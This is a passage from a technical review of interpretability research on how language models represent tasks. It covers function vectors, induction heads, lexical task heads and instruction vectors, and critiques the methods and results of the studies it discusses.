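Shuffling the labels produces prompts *q* in which the answers no longer match their inputs, such as "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". The model now has no consistent rule to infer, so it assigns less probability to the correct answer *y*, "dirty".

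**Insert the average and score the change.** They ran the model on *q* again, replacing the output of head *j* with its average from the intact prompts. The change in the probability of *y* is the head's causal indirect effect:

*CIEⱼ(q) = P(y | q, with aⱼ replaced by āⱼ(t)) − P(y | q)*.

Suppose the model assigns "dirty" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the replacement. The head's effect on this prompt is then 0.07. For most heads, the effect would be close to zero.

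To choose the top heads, they averaged each head's effect over the shuffled prompts of each task and then over all tasks, which gives its average indirect effect. The heads with the highest averages form the set *A*, which contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The 10 GPT-J heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples, here "cold" and "small".

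**Sum their averages.** The function vector for the task is

*v(t) = Σⱼ āⱼ(t)*, with *j* running over *A*.

The set *A* of heads is the same for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ between tasks, so the antonym vector differs from the English-to-French vector.

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals.

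| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The columns without examples are the harder test, because a prompt with shuffled labels still shows the format and the kind of word that should come next. This is why GPT-J scores 39.1% on shuffled prompts even without the vector. On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% without examples in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

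### What a function vector contains

A function vector seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow, rather than simply making certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues tested this by converting the antonym vector directly into word probabilities. The top words included "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest reversal but are not answers to most queries. The researchers then built a new vector that matched the original's probabilities for its top 100 words. In GPT-J, the new vector produced the right antonym 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. A vector fitted to all 50,000 or so vocabulary items still reached only 39.6%. Adding a function vector in the late layers also had little effect.

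The antonym vector works in ordinary sentences too. When GPT-J was given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", its continuation contained the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. With the vector, GPT-J produced antonyms 52.7% of the time even when the prompt was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Some vectors may also carry over from one model to another. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a 6.4% improvement in classification accuracy from applying a larger model's vectors to smaller models.

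If function vectors encode tasks in a systematic way, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They formed a vector for "give the capital of the last country" from three others:

*v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)*.

In GPT-J, the combined vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the vector extracted from examples of the full task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. But with the combined vector, the model gave the antonym of the last word only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with ten examples, and translated the last word into French correctly 6% of the time, compared with 45%. A model may therefore be able to do both parts of a task and still fail with the combined vector. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when selecting a word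 and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts it will come next. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the model reaches "Harry" again, an induction head attends to "Potter" and makes it more likely. Copying alone could not produce "dirty" in the antonym prompt, because the word has not appeared there.

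Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. To score each head for induction, they gave the models a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, and measured the share of the head's attention that went from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. Their function-vector score is the causal indirect effect used by Todd and colleagues.

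Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are related. In most models, the typical function-vector head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt ran each ablation in two ways. They first removed the top 1–20% of heads on one score, either induction or function-vector, by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. They then did the same but spared any head in the top 2% on the other score. They identified function-vector heads with 26 tasks and measured the effect of the ablations on 19 others, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

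Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In the version with exclusions, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

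Earlier studies credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on that measure in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with scale. A model's ability to use a long context is therefore a poor measure of its ability to learn a task from ten examples.

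Yin and Steinhardt used the published training checkpoints of the Pythia models to follow individual heads. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more functions.

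The division may be less sharp than it appears from the two scores. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes "readers", which are induction heads that match on a feature of a class instead of an identical token. The general pattern also has exceptions. Llama 2 7B had very low function-vector scores, and in Pythia 2.8B adding the vectors did not restore most of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels.

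### How examples combine into a vector

The 2023 studies showed that such vectors exist but not how a model constructs them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a function vector for each individual prompt, then masked the model's attention so that the last token could see only one example and the query. This gave a separate vector *vᵢ* for each example. The full vector was close to a weighted sum of these:

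*v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ*.

The average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

Function-vector heads usually attend more to later examples, but their attention also depends on how informative each example is. For instance, "A → A" fits both copying a letter and converting it to uppercase, while "b → B" rules out copying. In prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was stronger when the representation of each example could include information from earlier examples. The heads therefore help identify the task as well as transport the result.

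*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why such sums form. It studies simplified transformers with linear attention, trained to infer a linear rule from example pairs. It proves that if a separate token stands between each input and output, like the arrow in the antonym prompt, training can settle on a solution in which these tokens hold weighted sums of the examples. The sums do not help the simplified model under ordinary conditions, but they become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because they provide a backup copy of the examples. Real language models do not always train with dropped tokens, but Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances, such as position encodings and normalization, have the same effect.

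### Tasks that one vector cannot express

The theory also predicts that task vectors can fail. If a task vector is a weighted sum of examples, inserting it should be like giving the model a single blended example. In the linear setting, a model given one example with input *x₁* and output *y₁* can only estimate the rule as *W = y₁x₁ᵀ*. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of *y₁*.

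Such a rule cannot swap two different vectors unless one is the negative of the other. Suppose *W* maps *x* to *y* and *y* back to *x*. Both are then multiples of *y₁*, so *y = cx* for some number *c*. Applying the rule to *y* gives *x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x*, so *c* is either 1, which makes *x* and *y* the same vector, or −1, which makes them opposites.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on LLaMA 7B by mixing a task with its inverse. In the mixed version of the uppercase task, "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and with a task vector.

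| Mixed task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap uppercase and lowercase | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Swap present tense and "-ing" form | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Swap singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Swap English and Spanish | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copy | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Swapping case is the clearest failure. The model does it perfectly from examples, and the vectors for each direction alone reach 0.91 and 0.99, but with the vector for the mixed task the model produces the right letter, often in the wrong case. The theory allows exceptions for copying and antonyms, assuming that an antonym's vector is roughly the negative of the original word's.

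The antonym result has a simpler explanation, though. If a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has, as Todd and colleagues propose, then "give the opposite" is one procedure that works for both "happy" and "sad", whereas swapping case requires the model to select one of two procedures based on the input. That difference would produce the same table even if antonyms were not negatives of each other. Under either explanation, the antonym task that researchers favour is unusually easy for a single vector.

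Constraints on a response may resemble case swapping more than antonyms. Whether a response should contain "experience" depends on the prompt, and whether the model should write the word now depends on what it has already written. A fixed vector that cannot choose between two letter cases may also carry such conditions poorly. This extrapolates from one-token tasks, and none of these studies tested it on IFEval's constraints.

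Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain the weakness of fixed vectors differently. Examples do two things to an attention head: they add information, and they draw attention away from the query. If *u′* is what the head would output without the examples, its actual output is

*u = wu′ + b*,

where *b* is the contribution from the examples and *w* is the share of attention left for everything else. If 40% of a head's attention goes to the examples, then *w* is 0.6. A fixed vector adds something like *b* but leaves out the scaling, which acts on whatever the current input is. Xiong and colleagues store averages of both and apply them at every layer and at positions throughout the query and the response.

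Xiong and colleagues' method did best overall among training-free methods on eight tasks and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Ordinary task vectors captured much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks such as converting to uppercase, but failed on tasks that require several steps of reasoning about the input. When Xiong and colleagues switched off their intervention at one layer and position at a time, a few sites accounted for most of the effect, and these sites differed between tasks. This is evidence against models storing every task in a single location. It does not rule out tasks sharing attention heads, because each site combines all the heads in a layer.

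More complex tasks may also produce less distinct vectors. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) plots task vectors for tasks about ordered relations and finds that they overlap more as the prompts become more complex. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, so the overlap only suggests that the vectors themselves are less distinct.

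### Dependence on format and language

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors on 20 other prompt templates, which differed only in details such as the symbols between inputs and outputs. Most of the effect remained. In GPT-J without examples, the vectors raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) made larger changes to the prompts. It presented seven relations, including antonyms, as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, so its results extend to much larger models than most of this research covers.

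Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. In one test of how such vectors affect output, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty →". Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts raised the probability of the first syllables of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

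The way researchers build function vectors may explain why the vectors mix information about the relation with information about the format. Shuffling the labels destroys the relation but leaves the format intact, so the procedure selects heads that carry the relation. The function vector is the sum of those heads' outputs, which can also include information about the format.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across different formats. They found these heads in similar layers, but the top five did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads in any of the four models. They call vectors built from these heads concept vectors. In the same test, concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, regardless of the format they came from, but they had weaker effects overall when the formats matched. A model can therefore represent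 "antonym" in an abstract form without relying mainly on that form to produce antonyms. In compliance research, a probe could similarly find a signal common to many wordings and constraint types even if other components control the response.

### Shared heads do not imply shared compliance

The work on function vectors supports the weak hypothesis for task encoding. The evidence that "the same heads serve many tasks" is slightly weaker than that phrase suggests, because Todd and colleagues averaged head scores over all tasks before choosing the top heads. This method returns one common set whether or not scoring each task separately would select the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are more convincing, because heads chosen with 26 tasks also mattered for 19 others. All of these tasks were presented through examples, so the results don't show whether a written instruction such as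 "give the antonym" uses the same heads.

None of this shows that the shared heads determine whether a model succeeds. Todd and colleagues computed their averages only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a function vector cannot be used to identify what distinguishes successes from failures. The antonym vector is also the same for every query, so it cannot account for why it produces the right antonym for 48.2% of words and not for the rest.

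Heads that carry task information can work against the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) examined three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on tasks such as labelling a pair of numbers A if their sum exceeds 7 and B otherwise. Wang selected heads that responded to the labels in the examples and measured whether each one pushed the model towards the correct label (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

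The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, so the models were not far above guessing on these two-way choices. But the same experiment shows that an average can hide a head's role. In that model, removing the writers reduced support for the correct label and removing the cancellers increased it by a similar amount, while removing both changed almost nothing. The roles also depended on the task. In Pythia 410M, one group of heads suppressed correct answers on a number task and correct capitals when the prompt named a country, but supported correct antonyms.

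We can learn even less from these experiments about whether a model is willing to do a task. Both 2023 studies used base models, which had not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. An antonym prompt contains nothing that would lead such a model to refuse, and no rule that conflicts with the task. If the model answers "clean →" with "tidy", it has misidentified the task or failed to carry it out.

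The per-prompt function vectors of Wang, Wang and colleagues would allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect antonym prompts on which a model succeeds and fails, compute a function vector for each, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. All the prompts would involve the same task, so the probe could not rely on task differences. If the probe also separated successes from failures on translation and plurals, the shared heads would carry information about success as well as task identity.

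## How models represent a task stated in words

A list of antonym pairs ending in "clean →" and the instruction "Give the antonym of clean" call for the same answer, but only the second prompt names the task. If the model uses the same attention heads for both, it can identify a task regardless of how the prompt conveys it. If it uses different heads, function vectors may reflect a mechanism for learning from examples that has little bearing on instructions. The evidence is split, largely because researchers look for different kinds of heads. The heads with the largest causal effect mostly differ between the two kinds of prompt, while the heads whose output spells out the task are mostly the same.

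### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the function-vector method of Todd and colleagues, which scores attention heads by their effect on prompts with shuffled labels. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text that gives no information about the task. For "Create an opposing term", they used three kinds of replacement:

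- a random string of tokens, each about as probable under the model as the token it replaced
- a fragment of Wikipedia of similar length and probability, such as "Based in Toledo"
- an instruction for another task, such as "Provide the plural version"

The choice of replacement matters because a Wikipedia fragment removes any sign of a task, while another instruction removes only the information about which task it is. Davidson and colleagues found somewhat different heads with the third kind of replacement than with the other two, but they averaged all three for their main results. The average does not distinguish a head that only registers the presence of an instruction from one that represents a specific task, such as "antonym". The first kind of head would be an interesting candidate for a compliance mechanism shared across tasks.

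Llama 3.1 405B wrote up to about 200 short instructions and 200 longer ones for each of 50 tasks. The researchers kept the five that worked best for each task and model. They then built the vectors as Todd and colleagues had, using the top 20 attention heads, in 12 Llama and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt that contained only the query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models without any vector, which gives the range within which a vector can help.

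| Model | Query alone | Query with instruction | Query with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 15.3% | 71.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 10.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 7.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B, base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B, tuned | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

The instruction vectors therefore capture much, but not all, of what an instruction provides. They are also less robust than vectors from examples. Both kinds perform worse in the other's setting, but the performance of the instruction vectors drops more.

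Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models, the exception being the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the benefit must come from the larger size of the intervention. Size probably doesn't explain everything, because doubling a vector was less competitive when the researchers chose the best layer for each intervention or tested the vectors in the less favourable setting. The two vectors may also carry different information. Davidson and colleagues leave the relative contributions of size and information to future work.

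### Few heads in common, but more than chance

The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in the two Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the two Llama 3.1 8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt rely on mostly different heads. That is a fair description of the top 20, but the overlap is still about ten times what chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.4 heads, on average. In the 3B models, which have 672 heads, they would share about 0.6.

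A cutoff of 20 heads may also suit examples better than instructions. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for examples had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the causal effect of the top 20 for instructions. If a model reads an instruction using many heads with small effects, their ranking will be noisy, and some heads that serve both purposes will fall just outside one of the lists.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the heads are interchangeable by building mixed vectors, which combine the list of heads from one kind of prompt with those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Mixed vectors did worse than matched ones. In most cases, accuracy fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than with the reverse combination. The researchers infer that instructions draw on heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the main heads for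 examples matter less for instructions. The heads' average effects, measured in percentage points of probability for the correct answer, complicate this inference.

| Model | Examples: example heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
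| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In absolute terms, instruction heads help more with examples than example heads do with instructions, as Davidson and colleagues point out. But the best heads have larger effects when the prompt contains examples, and the asymmetry reverses when effects are measured relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt. Instruction heads have 16–25% of the effect of example heads on examples, while example heads have 28–50% of the effect of instruction heads on instructions. The results with mixed vectors don't resolve the question, because each swap changes both the heads and the source of their outputs. Outputs from examples may carry a clearer task signal, whichever heads they come from.

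Even the shared heads produce different outputs depending on how the prompt presents the task. Their average outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples, although this difference shrank in later layers. Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation can be nearly perpendicular when the prompts differ in format. A head may therefore carry information about both the task and how the prompt expressed it.

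### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for shared machinery in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They used the logit lens to look at what each head writes into the residual stream, rather than ranking heads by causal effect. The logit lens converts an activation directly into scores for the words in the vocabulary, as if the activation had come from the model's last layer.

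In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top words for some attention heads describe the task. When the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for one head in layer 16 include "cities" and "towns". The same head gives "cities" after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". That prompt doesn't contain the word "city", so the head cannot just be copying it. When the prompt is a question about which company makes a product, the head gives "companies". A head in layer 13 gives "opposite" and "reverse" when the task is to give antonyms, and "multiple" when it is to give plurals.

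Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For each of 17 simple tasks, they listed words that describe the task. They identified heads separately for two prompting styles, instructions and examples, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. A head qualifies for a style if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the task's list for at least 10% of the prompts. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both styles.

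To test whether the shared heads have the same function in both cases, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't indicate the task. They replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from country-capital prompts. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from examples or from any of several wordings of the instruction. Averages from prompts about currencies did not have the same effect, even though that task uses some of the same heads, so the effect depends on what the heads output, not just on which heads are active.

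This intervention recovered 10–90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. For tasks at the lower end, most of the computation must happen outside the boosted heads, or in a form that the logit lens does not reveal. On three tasks that chain two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located, boosting the heads for both steps recovered 12–50% of performance.

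### Weak activation and competing tasks

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In one set of prompts, all asking Llama 3.1 8B for antonyms of the same words, accuracy varied by a factor of four. Yang and colleagues propose that some prompts activate the lexical task heads too weakly. These heads appear to guide a second group, the retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to answers such as "Tokyo". If the guidance is weak, the retrieval heads may retrieve something merely associated with the query. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gives the name of the film instead of "Dodge".

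Correct prompts activated more lexical task heads than incorrect ones, and those heads had larger outputs. The number or strength of active heads also rose with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks, but in that analysis the researchers varied the number of examples in the prompt, not the wording of an instruction. More examples change many things in a model at once, so the correlation alone is weak evidence about why one wording works better than another.

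The interventions are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from correct prompts. This corrected some of the errors. It also led more retrieval heads to produce the right answer, as expected from the proposed sequence of steps. Accuracy on these prompts could only rise, so the experiment doesn't show how the same boost would affect prompts the model already answers correctly. It also doesn't show that weak activation of the task heads caused the original errors, since a strong enough boost might also correct errors with a different cause.

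Some failures seem to involve a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second pair could link a product either to its producer or to its country, and the model answered "America". Yang and colleagues compared such prompts with others that had the same queries but unambiguous examples. The ambiguous prompts activated the "producer" heads less and the "country" heads more. Because the queries were the same, their difficulty cannot explain this difference. The researchers describe the evidence as initial. A further test would be to suppress the "country" heads and check whether the model then answers "Dodge", the producer.

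Competition between tasks may also be a useful way to think about instructions. Heo and colleagues found that rewording a prompt moved its activation along the direction that predicted compliance, but they did not identify the components responsible. Work on lexical task heads suggests that some wordings may evoke the intended task more strongly relative to its competitors. Testing this would require measuring the heads on IFEval-style prompts, where the competitor might be the model's usual way of writing a resume.

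### How far the shared machinery extends

Different selection methods explain much of the apparent conflict between an overlap of 73% and one of four heads out of 20. Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's effect over all their tasks, which favours heads that help with many of them. The layer-16 head that names cities, companies and countries might matter for a handful of tasks and still rank low. Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, without fixing the number. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the heads they selected were largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads. Both results can be true if a model processes examples and instructions with different general-purpose heads but also has task-specific heads that respond to either.

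The threshold for a lexical task head is low, since a head can fail to name the task in 90% of prompts and still count as shared. The researchers' sensitivity analysis shows how the number of heads falls under stricter criteria, but not whether the overlap would stay at 73%. The word lists are also a matter of judgement, although lists written by other language models led to comparable heads. Unrelated tasks, such as translation and factual questions, often had quite different sets of heads. Loose criteria are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the overlap between prompting styles, since they should inflate the overlap between tasks as well.

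That control is some evidence against the single-mechanism hypothesis, because different tasks share fewer heads than two presentations of the same task do. Related tasks still share many heads, which fits the weak form of the hypothesis. But if "translate into German" and "name the capital" use different heads even to identify the task, then a model has several partly overlapping sets of task heads rather than one.

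The strength of lexical task heads is also the closest thing so far to a compliance signal with a known source, because it separates success from failure on a single task. But each task has its own signal, computed from that task's heads and word list. To establish the strong form, researchers would need to show that a common component raises or lowers all of these signals together.

Constraints on a response may not fit this scheme. Yang and colleagues identified heads that decode to "Python" and boosted them while the model was writing JavaScript. A moderate boost made the model switch to Python 90% of the time, and a stronger one made it write "Python Python" over and over. The output of a lexical head is close to the word itself, which is harmless when the word names a task such as "opposite" and the boost is moderate. But if the instruction is "Do not use the word 'experience'", a head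 that writes "experience" into the residual stream might make the mistake more likely. The study covers only tasks with simple verbal descriptions, so it is unknown whether models represent prohibitions this way.

### The state at the end of the instruction

Both studies of prompting styles took their measurements at the last token of the prompt, after the query, when the model has already combined the instruction with the word it applies to. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. The query comes later, so the residual stream there can hold the task but not the answer. They call this task representation an instruction vector, which is different from the function vectors that Davidson and colleagues extracted from instructions.

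The study used three versions of OLMo-2, each in sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version made from it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, and a version made from the SFT model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Four of the eight tasks formed pairs with identical queries. In one pair, the model received an adjective and had to produce either its antonym or its comparative, so the instruction alone determined whether the answer to "big" was "small" or "bigger".

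Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the model on the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the end of the instruction. They then ran it on the query with a filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's residual stream at one or more layers with the saved one. The correct answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the saved state must have carried usable information about the instruction. The effect was strongest at particular layers or combinations of layers.

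Patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects, which the researchers call superadditivity. In symbols, if *f* is the improvement from a patch and *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the saved states at two layers, then

*f(xᵢ and xⱼ together) ≥ f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ)*.

When the task was to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 of the 1B model together was among the most effective combinations, while patching either layer alone had much less effect. Statistical tests supported this inequality between combined and single-layer effects for all models and tasks.

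However, one of the two measures, reciprocal rank, makes superadditivity easy to produce. It is 1 if the correct answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. Suppose the answer starts at rank 100, and each patch makes its rank five times better. Either patch alone moves it to rank 20, a gain of 0.04. Both together move it to rank 4, a gain of 0.24, which is three times the sum of the separate gains. Yet the patches do not interact in this example, since each has the same proportional effect on rank with or without the other.

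The second measure is the change in the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This measure is more informative, and the inequality held for it as well. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that a patch with large values can raise the logits of all tokens at once. Their paired tasks would allow a better measure, the difference between the logits of "small" and "bigger" for the same query, which would not change if a patch raised every logit equally.

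If the interaction is real, it may occur because the query tokens need both an early and a more complete version of the final punctuation mark's state, so neither patch alone helps much. In the full prompt, the punctuation mark collects information from the instruction at every layer. A patch at layer 3 provides the early version, which the query tokens use in the layers before the second patch, but later layers can't complete it because the shortened prompt contains no instruction. The second patch, at layer 7, provides the more complete version.

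Most patching and ablation studies test one component at a time. If an instruction takes effect through several layers jointly, such tests will underestimate each layer's effect and may miss the compliance mechanism. Jiang's warning about null results from ablating a single direction has a similar practical implication, though it was based on redundant copies of the same information.

### Do instruction vectors select circuits?

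Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested how well the task can be identified from the residual stream at the end of an instruction. They collected 200 paraphrases of each instruction in the paired tasks and trained a linear probe to recognize the task. The probe was over 98% accurate in both base and tuned models. The tasks did not separate cleanly in two-dimensional plots, so distinguishing them may require more than two dimensions.

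This measures task identity, and the test is not very demanding. Paraphrases of "state its antonym" are likely to mention opposites, unlike paraphrases of "state its comparative form", so a classifier given only the words might do nearly as well. The probe shows only that the information is available before the model reads the query, and it was not trained to predict success.

They also make the more ambitious claim that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", where a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. On this view, early layers build the instruction vector in much the same way for every task, and the vector then determines which later components process the query.

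Because superadditivity makes it risky to test components one by one, the researchers traced routes through the model without intervening. They replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the current input, which turns the model into a sum of paths from input tokens to the output. To limit the number of paths, they followed each attention head only to the token it attended to most, and kept only paths that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. They ran this analysis only on the 1B models because of memory limits.

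More of these paths usually started at the end of the instruction than at any other token. The exception was the prompt "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'.", where most started at the first full stop. By then the task has been fully stated and only the answer format is missing. This supports the idea that the model summarizes an instruction once it has enough information, rather than at a fixed position.

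The evidence for similar early circuits and different later ones is weaker than the paper's numbers make it look. One table gives the Jaccard similarity between sets of active heads (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). For the comparative task in the base model, it is 0.91 in layers 0–1 and 0.24 in layers 14–15. These figures compare two settings of the path-tracing method on the same task. One setting follows only the most-attended token (*k* = 1), and the other follows the top two (*k* = 2). The table therefore shows that this choice affects the early results little and the later results a good deal, but it does not show whether antonyms and comparatives use the same heads.

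The claim rests mainly on plots of head activity for the four paired tasks. The plots for antonyms, comparatives and animal colours look nearly identical in the first layers and diverge later. The pattern at the final full stop of the flying task is markedly different, while the pattern at its first full stop looks more like the one at the end of the colour instruction.

Both halves of the pattern have other possible explanations. The early similarity may arise because the instructions all end in a full stop, and a model's first layers may process all full stops similarly. The later differences may arise because the researchers kept only paths that lead to the correct answer. Paths to "small" could well pass through different heads than paths to "bigger", whether or not the instruction vector selected them. A more direct test would insert the antonym vector into a prompt for comparatives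 and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern. Without that test, "circuit selector" is a plausible but unproven interpretation of the plots.

### Base and tuned models

Davidson and colleagues used four versions of the OLMo-2 7B model, which its developers published after each stage of training. Vectors from examples worked in all four, but vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model, improved after SFT and again after DPO, and changed little after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

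With the instruction in the prompt, the base model was still nearly as accurate (82.4%) as the three later versions (83–84%). On these simple tasks, tuning seems to have changed how well 20 heads can capture the instruction more than how well the model can follow it. Llama 3.1 8B improved more, from 76.7% to 85.1%, so greater ability may explain part of the difference in that model.

Davidson and colleagues also added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, this raised accuracy substantially, nearly to the level the same vectors reached in the tuned versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Where the transfer works, the base model's later layers must already be able to respond to the vector, and tuning may mainly have made the model better at producing it. Tuning did not change the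 number of top heads shared between examples and instructions in either main Llama size, but the heads specific to instructions moved several layers earlier on average.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues reach a different conclusion about OLMo-2. They write that a base model can form the same instruction vectors, but that these vectors cannot select circuits without instruction tuning. Some of their results fit this poorly. Patching the end of the instruction also worked in the base models, and its effects were superadditive there too. The tuned versions used layers similar to each other's but different from the base model's, and their effects spread over more combinations of layers. At 7B, the tuned versions also gained more from patching, while the 1B results showed no clear trend. Instruction tuning therefore looks more like a refinement of an existing process than the source of a new one.

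### Early formation and just-in-time formation

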